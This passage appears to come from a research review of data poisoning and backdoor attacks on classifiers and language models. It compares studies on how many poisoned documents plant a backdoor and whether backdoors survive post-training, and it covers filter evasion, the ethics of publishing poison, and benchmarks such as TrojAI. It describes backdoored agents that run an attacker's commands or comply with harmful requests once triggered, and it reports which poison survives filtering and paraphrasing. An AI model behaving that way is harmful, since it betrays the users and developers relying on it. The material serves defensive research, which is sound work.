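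| Share of training data | Poisoning papers whose attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers whose attacker alters this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% (estimate) |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of practitioners gave no answer. Most papers study the 10–30% range, which is the least common in practice. The real mismatch is probably larger, because the comparison counts all public data as data an attacker could alter. A company might take half its images from the web, but an attacker could edit at most a tiny fraction of the source websites, so an attack that needs 20% of the data would fail.

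Companies may still be vulnerable, however. The papers in the comparison mostly attack image classifiers, and the few hundred documents that were enough in the language model experiments mentioned earlier would be a far smaller share of a large corpus. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) also fine-tuned someone else's model, which could already have been poisoned. A question about public sources also doesn't cover insiders, such as the disgruntled labellers in the 2022 survey.

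Researchers also test different kinds of systems from the ones companies run. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. One in five papers experimented on a real machine learning system, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 63% used image data. By contrast, over half of the 271 practitioners worked with data that had at most about 1,000 features (measured properties) per item, far fewer than a typical photograph has.

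### Researchers inside working systems

A case study covers less than a survey but examines one system closely. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, studied systems that outsiders normally can't inspect. Their case studies all concern evasion, so they provide no count of poisoning attacks, but they are the best illustration here of what researchers can learn from access to a working system.

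Facebook describes the model that classifies posts as spam as the last of four layers of defence. Earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour such as posting too fast. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. An experiment that attacks only the final model therefore omits most of the defences a real spammer faces. The same layers would presumably also hinder poisoning if someone used thousands of fake accounts to file false reports and corrupt the training labels. But this description comes from the company's own experience, and outsiders can't check how well the layers work.

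In another case study, a cybersecurity company let the researchers search the logs of its phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the real sites they may be imitating. In July 2022, the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The tricks were simple, such as blurring a logo, cropping it or changing the style of the company's name. None appeared to require the mathematical optimisation that most academic attacks use, though the researchers admit only the attackers could confirm this.

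The logs also showed that the company uses the analysts' decisions on uncertain pages to improve the detector, so criminals supply some of the material it learns from. A survey question about "public sources" might easily miss this poisoning route, because the respondent may think of the pages as the company's own security data.

The researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, a limitation that would be much more serious in a search for poisoning. Successful poisoning could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and that page would never reach the analysts. To look for poisoning, researchers would also need a random sample of the pages that the detector approved.

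A third case study used submission records from a 2021 competition in which entrants disguised phishing pages to evade detectors. The winning team made 320 queries to the detectors and the third-placed entrant made 608, but the winning attack took two people 42 days, while the third-placed one took one person 12 days. The number of queries was therefore a poor measure of the effort involved. The poison rate has a similar weakness, since planting ten documents on carefully chosen websites can take more work than posting ten thousand on a forum.

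Researchers can't extrapolate from these detailed findings to a whole industry. The phishing study covers one unnamed company, one month and the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Companies that let researchers in are probably also more confident in their security than those that refuse, or at least have better logs.

Researchers could combine the two designs by surveying many companies and then checking a random sample of the positive answers. About 780 respondents (26%) answered "yes" in the 2025 survey. Suppose 50 of them, chosen at random, let an independent investigator see the relevant data and logs under a promise of confidentiality. If 5 of the 50 cases turned out to be poisoning, the corrected rate would be about 2.6%, with a wide margin of error. The investigators would also need to examine some companies that answered "no", because checking only the positive answers can't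 reveal attacks that respondents missed.

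## Experiments that poison models on purpose

Researchers can also learn what poisoning does by poisoning their own models. They usually train one model on clean data and another on the same data with poisoned samples mixed in, keep everything else equal, and compare the two. Unlike the victim of a real attack, they know exactly what they planted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents can put a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. It is much less clear whether such documents would get into a commercial developer's training corpus, or whether the backdoor would still work once the developer had finished training.

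### Clean and poisoned twins

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a poisoning experiment small enough for an ordinary computer. They trained three simple classifiers on each of two sets, 8,000 images of handwritten digits and 8,000 of clothing. Then they retrained every classifier after poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of the images, and tested all of them on 2,000 clean images.

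One attack gave random images wrong labels. With 20% of the digits mislabelled, the accuracy of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, fell from 90% to 83%. The other attack planted a backdoor. With 5% of the digits poisoned, the same classifier's accuracy stayed at 90%, but the backdoor worked 98.6% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to the wrong labels at any poison rate, but its backdoor worked every time on the digits.

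The smallest dose in this experiment was 5% of the training set, or 400 images. Every training set had 8,000 images, so the results can't show whether the backdoor worked because of the percentage of poisoned images or the number.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

This distinction matters a lot for language models, because developers train larger models on more data. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For this model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents as long as the ones Souly and colleagues planted. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger corpus helps the attacker because it offers more places to put the same few documents.

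Souly and colleagues worked at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among other places. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of data. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

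The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it during pre-training. Researchers can't measure a backdoor that switches off refusals until later training has taught the model to refuse, because a newly pre-trained model continues harmful text as readily as any other text.

These 72 models had no unpoisoned counterparts, so the researchers measured each model's perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely options for each token. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens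 for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but three doses can't locate the threshold precisely. One model might need 110 poisoned documents and another 240. If the required number grew from just over 100 to 250 while the training data grew 22-fold, and that pattern continued, increasing the data 100-fold further would raise the number to only about 1,000, which would still be a concern. The training curves also support the description "near-constant", since models of different sizes learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

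Souly and colleagues then tried other behaviours and stages of training. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned samples when many were in the same training step. The backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

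In post-training, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the input contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, similarly reports that tens of poisoned samples were often enough in earlier work.

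The main limit of the 250-document result is that it describes models straight after pre-training, so it is not evidence that 250 web pages can compromise a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not assess how likely backdoors are to survive realistic safety post-training. They report in an appendix that their pre-training attacks did not persist through the post-training they tried, which was supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models. The backdoor also weakened when they trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean text, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

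### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public training corpus. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models matched clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models.

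Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, generated for US$5, and that harmful content increased by 4.8 percent. That could mean 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase. If 20 in 100 answers were harmful before the attack, about 25 would be harmful afterward in the first case and 21 in the second. Both effects are much weaker than a backdoor that works nearly every time, but any patient who asks about vaccines could encounter the harmful content.

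Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The check could be useful only where somebody has compiled the facts, and a hospital would have to decide who reviews the false alarms.

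An article from NYU Langone, the hospital system that ran the study, says its researchers injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The study's abstract describes only the simulated attack on The Pile. The difference matters because the researchers could train their own models on an altered copy of a public corpus, but they had no way to alter GPT-4's training data and compare the result with a clean version.

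With enough poison, general performance does suffer. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) used more poison than the backdoor studies do. They trained matched clean and poisoned language models and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of training data that is poisoned and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

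A simple argument gives a = 2. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss. For small ε, the best parameters shift by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that shift, and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss functions are smooth enough and the clean model is at a proper minimum. The exponent they measured suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in real training.

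Halder and colleagues propose that rare, extreme examples are responsible, and they test the idea mathematically in a simplified regression model. There, the damage scales with the amount of poison raised to an exponent that depends on q, a number that is lower when extreme examples are more common. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in step with the number of samples, and 2 − 2/q when samples are plentiful. With q = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to about 1/22 in the first case and 1/1,000 in the second. They offer the link to language models only as a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from damage measured at 5% poison to damage at 0.001%, especially for a commercial model whose training details are secret.

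### Whether poison survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the gap that Souly and colleagues left. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

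The backdoor survived every stage of the clean post-training. For one type of trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. For another type, the rates were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Clean models never issued the malicious command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for their clean counterpart.

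The 92.7% success rate isn't comparable with rates from single attempts, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. A single-attempt rate as low as about 8% could produce that figure. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work, which is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use.

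Hu and colleagues also planted far more than 250 documents, about 500,000 at 0.1% of the corpus. They tried smaller doses in the largest model with the weaker trigger, again with 32 attempts per request. The agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests at 2,500 documents and 0.8% at 50,000. More poison presumably didn't weaken the attack, so the difference is probably noise from single training runs. Even at the full dose, the run used for this comparison reached 20.0% while the other two averaged about 6%, for an overall average of 10.5%.

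Those 2,500 documents were short and added up to about 500,000 tokens, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment added up to 420,000. So a similar amount of poisoned text was enough for a reliable gibberish backdoor before post-training, but barely enough for a command backdoor after it. The experiments differ in both the behaviour and the stage of training, so they can't show which difference matters more.

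Hu and colleagues say the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues shows that backdoors survive post-training, but that contradicts what Souly and colleagues wrote. Hu and colleagues' own result is better evidence that backdoors survive.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a different trend. They planted text that favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a competitor, and measured how often models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the effect remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. At a poison rate of 0.001%, there was no clear trend, and the effect was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the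 largest.

| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 600 million to 4 billion |
| Held constant as models grow | Number of poisoned documents | Share of poisoned tokens | Both |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Preference for one company | Running an attacker's command after a trigger |
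| Larger models before post-training | About equally affected | About equally affected at the highest dose | Low success, since the model hasn't yet learned the agent format |
| Larger models after clean post-training | No persistence in a limited test | Less affected at the highest dose | More affected |

These results don't strictly contradict each other. Post-training may remove a vague preference but leave a fixed link between a trigger and a command intact, because the clean examples rarely involve that link. In the agent experiment, model size is also confounded with the amount of training per parameter. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The obvious next step is to test both kinds of poison with the same post-training and the same model sizes. Until then, claims that larger models are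 safer or more vulnerable after post-training apply only to particular behaviours.

### What a laboratory can train and what outsiders must guess

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained their largest model in about nine hours on four servers of Nvidia H100 chips. In their 2025 study, Souly and colleagues trained nine 13-billion-parameter models. By the same rule, each took about 50 times as much computing as Graf's largest model, which would take 19 days on the same four servers. Training all nine would take more than five months.

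Outsiders can avoid some of this cost. The Pythia experiments were comparatively cheap because the model's developers had published its code, its intermediate versions and the internal state of the training program, so anyone could restart training halfway through. A university can also fine-tune an open model. Outsiders can even poison the fine-tuning of a commercial model, as they did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although they change only their own copy and can't see what the company did before. They can therefore check the number-versus-share result fairly easily for fine-tuning, but checking it for pre-training at 13 billion parameters requires a very large budget or a partner who has one.

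Only a commercial developer can run the most relevant experiment, however well funded other researchers are. It would put poisoned data through the developer's own collection, filtering and training, then compare the finished model with an otherwise identical one trained without the poison. The Anthropic researchers on the agent study had colleagues who know such a pipeline well, but the study used a public web corpus, a published model design and mostly open-source training tools. These choices make the study easier for others to repeat, but it provides no direct evidence about Claude.

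Filtering is the biggest unknown for outsiders. Graf and colleagues estimated its effect by tracing planted text through the open pipeline behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus. They found public comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages and inserted comments into stored copies instead of live sites. About 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these three percentages gives an overall rate of 0.13%.

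At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. But their comparison with the 250-document threshold favors the attacker, because their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored copy.

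The 5.5% pass rate could be very different for other developers. A developer whose filters pass half of such pages would take in nine times as much poison, and one who removes comment sections before filtering would take in almost none. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that commercial crawlers may differ from the public crawl they used in scope, frequency and filtering. The filters also did not seem to detect poison specifically, since pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages.

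Removing duplicates made no difference in this test, but the software looked only for duplicate documents. Also removing passages that recur across many pages might catch much more. Rewriting web text with a language model before training, as some developers do, could matter even more. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. A developer who rewrites everything may therefore be well protected against the exact attack in the 250-document experiment but poorly against propaganda.

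Outsiders must also guess what happens after pre-training. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add a middle phase of training on more high-quality data, and nobody knows how this phase affects poisoning. Commercial developers keep most of their post-training data private, along with the amount they use. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. Vulnerability did rise steeply across the three sizes they tested, but they used only one post-training recipe, and the company-preference results give reason not to assume that other recipes or behaviours would produce the same trend.

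A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing its filtering rules. It could add harmless marked samples to its raw data and publish the share that reached training. It could also repeat the 2025 gibberish experiment on a model it never intends to release, using its real post-training process. This would cost more but would answer the question Souly and colleagues left open.

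### Whether to publish the poison

Researchers differ in how much of an attack they release. Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld the code and data because these might help malicious actors carry out such attacks. They justified publishing the rest partly by saying that the attacks were already in the literature and that they had shown none that survives realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did show an attack that survives it, for a far more harmful behaviour, and released their code. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so even the same researchers don't seem to follow a fixed rule.

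Souly and colleagues also argue that publicity favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their poison first and defenders can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. Moving second helps defenders only if inspection works, and it's hard to find 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens without knowing the trigger. At present, the argument better supports telling developers about the threat than giving everybody working poison.

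The main argument for releasing everything is that others can't check a result they can't reproduce. The low-dose agent runs show how much can depend on a single random seed, and the conflicting trends after post-training may come from small choices in how each team wrote its poison or counted successes. Graf and colleagues also released code, so another group could test each kind of poison in the other set-up. Defenders also need samples. A company that wants to test its filters against the 2025 poison has to recreate it from the paper, so two companies may test against different versions.

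The argument against release is that code saves attackers work and may show them which designs survive cleaning. It probably saves them little work in writing poison, since Alber and colleagues spent only US$5 on 2,000 false articles. Getting those articles past the filters of a developer whose pipeline they can't see is harder, so detailed filtering rules are more sensitive than poisoned samples. Graf and colleagues similarly note that the published data sources and filtering tools of open models let an attacker rehearse, although they add that nobody has yet measured how much this helps. They could estimate the 0.13% rate only because of the same openness.

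Code for a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands deserves more caution than code for one that makes a model output gibberish. Even with the more dangerous backdoor, researchers could release the measurement tools and clean training code to everyone and give the poison only to people they have vetted.

For the 2025 study, the trained models would probably be more useful to other researchers than the withheld code. They include 48 models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and 24 trained with 100, which did not develop a backdoor. Anyone developing a detector could test it on models of up to 13 billion parameters that are already known to have or lack a backdoor, without using months of computing time to train them. Criminals would gain very little from a model that writes nonsense when its prompt contains a particular phrase.

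## Benchmark design and changing attack methods

Researchers can compare two poisoning experiments only if both used the same test. A benchmark is a shared test, usually a published dataset with rules for running an attack or defence and a way of scoring it. A benchmark for data poisoning has to specify the dataset, the model, the training recipe, the amount of poison, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Changing just one of these can make the strongest attack the weakest. Benchmarks also become outdated, because attackers can study the defences that did well and change their methods.

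### How test conditions change the ranking of attacks

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared four attacks on image classifiers that earlier researchers had tested under different conditions. It first reproduced each attack under roughly its original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision and convex polytope are designed to make a model misclassify one particular image, while the other two plant a backdoor. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in 100 trials.

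| Attack | Original conditions | ResNet-18 as the victim | Usual training methods | Smaller changes to the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 51% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 12% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 11% | 59% |

Feature collision ranked first under its original conditions but last against ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the network in its original tests. Convex polytope's success rate didn't change against ResNet-18 because its original test already used that network, but it fell to 12% (19% according to the paper's main text) when the victim trained with the standard optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped the images, as most developers do.

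In the last column, the attacker may alter each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The original feature collision attack had no such limit. It was presented as clean-label, but in one example it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable, which a person checking the data would probably notice.

Some of the original papers also used very few trials. The hidden-trigger paper ran ten on randomly chosen pairs of classes, which gives a 69% success rate a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 trials, the standard error is below 5 points. That is still too large to rank success rates of 92%, 88% and 86% confidently, but a fall from 92% to 4% is clearly real.

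The amount of poison is hard to standardise. The original tests used between 5 and 800 poisoned images, and researchers usually convert these numbers to a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same percentage can produce very different success rates in datasets of different sizes, so a benchmark should fix both the percentage and the number. Souly and colleagues later found that the number matters more than the percentage for language models.

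Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a benchmark that gives every attacker the same data, the same pixel limit and the same randomly drawn targets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may alter 1% of the training images. No attack was best in every setting. An attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim built on a network that the attacker had a copy of, but only 8.5% of the time when the victim used a different network and 2.3% when the victim trained a network from scratch. Another attack, Witches' Brew, was best against networks trained from scratch, succeeding 26% of the time.

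A company that wants to know which attack to worry about therefore has to find a test that closely resembles its own system. Such a test may not exist for many companies, because academic threat models often don't match practice.

### What an average success rate hides

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined how much an attack's success depends on its target. They took 100 test images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a model assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes. They ran each of the 900 attacks eight times, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

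The same attack, Witches' Brew, had scored 26% in the 2021 benchmark on the same dataset with the same share of poison. Xu and colleagues trained their models for 40 passes through the data instead of 200, used one network known to the attacker instead of three, and in this test attacked only aeroplanes. The two papers don't show which difference mattered most.

To predict which images are easy to poison, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded each model's answer for every test image after each of the 40 training passes. For each image, the share of the 4,000 answers that are correct measures how firmly clean models recognise it. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most firmly recognised images and 94% on the 50 least firmly recognised. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one car that clean models almost always recognised, and 99% of the time on another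 that they almost never recognised.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because clean models already got that car wrong, so the attacker only had to steer the error towards a chosen class. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later analysis but describe no such step for the comparison of the extremes, so the 94% may be too high. The 47% should be roughly right, because clean models rarely misclassify the images in that group.

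The measure also works better for extreme cases than for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.51. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In one test there, the attack succeeded more often on the most firmly recognised images (66%) than on the least firmly recognised (25%). Xu and colleagues suspect that their models had too few examples of each class to learn stable answers.

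They also propose a finer measure, the poisoning distance, which is how large a single adjustment to a clean model's parameters would have to be to produce the attacker's answer. This measure distinguishes between wrong classes, which matters because attacks on images of ships, for instance, succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest wrong class and 93% for the easiest. Outsiders who have a model's weights can calculate the poisoning distance in seconds, whereas the other measure requires the training data and 100 training runs.

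Poisoning a large share of the data can hide differences between targets. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 96% of the time on the most firmly recognised dogs and 99% of the time on the least firmly recognised. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%. Since real attackers probably control much less than 1% of most datasets, a benchmark that tests only 1% poisoning may miss the differences that matter most in practice.

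Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones does not reflect the real threat. This makes sense when the attacker needs one particular result, such as getting a face recognition system to mistake one person for another. But a fraudster who needs any one of 10,000 payments approved will choose an easy one, so for a bank the easiest targets are the worst case. Benchmarks should therefore include the full distribution of success rates across targets, which takes no extra work once the attacks have been run.

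### Benchmarks for language models

Language models need different benchmarks because attackers can poison them at several stages. *BackdoorLLM*, which Reese and colleagues describe as one of the first benchmarks of this kind, provides a common set of tools for training and testing backdoored versions of models such as Llama and Mistral. It covers poisoned training data, direct changes to a model's weights, interference with its internal states and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning. Only the first of these is data poisoning in the narrow sense, so a defence's average score across the whole benchmark would not measure how well it handles poisoned data.

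According to Reese and colleagues, *BackdoorLLM* showed that a backdoor with a low success rate can still make it much easier to get a model to answer harmful requests. It also suggested that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. Both results are reasons to include weak backdoors in benchmarks, though designers may be tempted to leave them out as failures.

Other benchmarks are narrower or newer. *PoisonBench* (2025) tests poisoned preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in post-training. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) evaluates a broad range of existing backdoor attacks and concludes that they are feasible and exceptionally stealthy. Researchers have also attacked systems that a general benchmark may not cover. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on code-suggestion tools, database software and chatbots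 with backdoors that span several turns of conversation.

It is unclear whether any of these benchmarks uses poison from a real attack. Neither Reese and colleagues' account of *BackdoorLLM* nor the stated aim of *ELBA-Bench* mentions any. Public incident records contain hardly any preserved samples, so benchmark designers would have very little to choose from.

Benchmark designers could start with real material whose effect on training nobody has established. For example, the Pravda network's pages are public, so a benchmark could measure how many of them get through a developer's filters. This would test the filters on text that somebody spread deliberately, though it wouldn't show whether the pages change a model's answers.

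### Benchmarks as a route for poisoning

Developers compete for high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to train on any data that raises them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong et al., 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. In one approach, the attacker publishes training data that raises the score but also plants a backdoor. In another, the attacker publishes a new benchmark with poisoned test questions and waits for developers to train on them. Developers aren't supposed to train on test questions, but they reportedly sometimes have.

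Wu and colleagues tried five versions of this attack on three text tasks and two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples. The benchmark score rose by 2 to 53 percentage points across all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of tests. In some versions, the developer had a language model rewrite the poisoned test questions and then deleted the rewrites that were too similar to the originals, and the backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

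The researchers ran each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The smallest gains might change, but chance is unlikely to explain high success rates in all 30 cases. When they instead used a training method that learns from preferences between answers, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

They also did not measure whether any developer would adopt the data, which they say may depend on the supplier's reputation, the cost and company policy. The rise in scores is weak evidence that developers would have a reason to adopt it, because for two of the three tasks the comparison was with a model that had no extra training. A clean dataset of the same kind would presumably have raised the score about as much, so a developer with a choice would have no reason to prefer the poisoned one. The attack seems most plausible where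 an attacker offers the only training data for a new benchmark.

Poison rates of 2% to 10% would be unrealistic for a web corpus but are reasonable here because the attacker writes the whole dataset. Developers should therefore keep provenance records for data they take from benchmarks, as they would for data from any other outside supplier.

### How attack methods have changed

Early attacks corrupted simple systems such as worm detectors and spam filters, and researchers then moved on to other basic classifiers. In 2017, *BadNets* introduced backdoors in image classifiers and showed that they could survive retraining for a new task. A year later, feature collision let attackers poison an image classifier without wrong labels. As developers began to collect training data from across the web, researchers showed that attackers could poison that too. More recent attacks target post-training.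 Reese and colleagues describe one that gets around a model's safety training by corrupting about 5% of its preference data, and another, against a newer training method, that needs only 0.5%. Researchers are now also studying backdoors in AI agents.

Defences haven't carried over well from one stage to the next. A program can gradually adjust the pixel values of an image until it finds a hidden trigger, but text consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted gradually. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods that work for images often fail for language and take a lot of work to adapt.

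### Why a defence can pass a test and still fail

A defence usually detects poison by a feature that known examples share. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and can design poison without that feature. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the poison from nine of the ten attacks in a benchmark, but none from the tenth. Its average score is 89%, but an attacker who knows the filter will use the tenth attack and get all the poison through.

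In the BenchDoor experiments, Wu and colleagues tried two existing filters that assume poisoned examples look more surprising to a language model than clean ones. The filter that scores the input text caught 3% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two, with its threshold set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the clean examples. The poisoned examples looked less surprising than the clean ones, the opposite of what the filters assume.

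Wu and colleagues mention that filtering in the opposite direction might help. Their figures suggest that reversing the second filter would give near-perfect detection on this benchmark, because in two of the three tasks every poisoned example scored lower on that filter than every clean one. But the reversed filter would still rely on an assumption about poison, as the original did, and an attacker who knew about it could look for poison that scores like clean data.

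Paraphrasing the poisoned examples with a language model removed nearly all triggers made of odd words or invisible characters, but left nearly all triggers that were part of an example's topic or format. A benchmark that contained only odd-word triggers would have made paraphrasing look like a complete defence. Some defences can also backfire. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to resist attacks sometimes taught it to recognise its own trigger better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

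A reasonable objection to testing only against adaptive attacks is that many real attackers know nothing about the defence. The person who flooded VirusTotal with near-identical files apparently made little effort to disguise them. A test that assumes a perfectly informed attacker may lead a company to reject a cheap filter that would stop most of the attacks the company actually faces. Researchers should report both the share of ordinary poison that a defence stops and the share it stops when the attacker knows how it works.

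Old samples lose value as attackers change their methods and as models change. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on poison designed for a different network, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. A library of poisoned images from 2018 would therefore make a modern system look safer than it is, because much of the old poison would fail even if the system had no defence.

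Incident reports become outdated for similar reasons, and the one on Tay already has limited relevance to current models. The exact messages or files in a report probably lose value fastest. Facts about who could write to the training data, how the company noticed the attack and how long that took should remain useful for longer, because they depend less on the type of model.

Old samples are still useful as a minimum test. An attacker looking for the easiest option will try methods that are already public, so a filter that misses ten-year-old spam tricks isn't ready for use. However, passing such a test isn't evidence that the filter will stop newer methods.

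### Hidden tests and repeated rounds in TrojAI

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, tried to address these problems by repeatedly setting new tests and keeping the answers secret. Between 2020 and 2024, its testers, led by NIST, built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of which had a backdoor. The research teams mostly had to identify the backdoored models. The tests progressed from image classification through text, games and malware detection to large language models.

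In a typical round, the teams received example models for developing their detectors. They then sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on hidden test models. The teams therefore could not inspect the test models by hand. Their research code also had to run without them present, which required a lot of extra engineering work.

Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours, so they could gradually learn the peculiarities of the hidden models from their scores. NIST kept a separate holdout set of models to check for this. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily became too specialised for one round, and that combining several detectors improved scores on the test set but gave mixed results on the holdout set.

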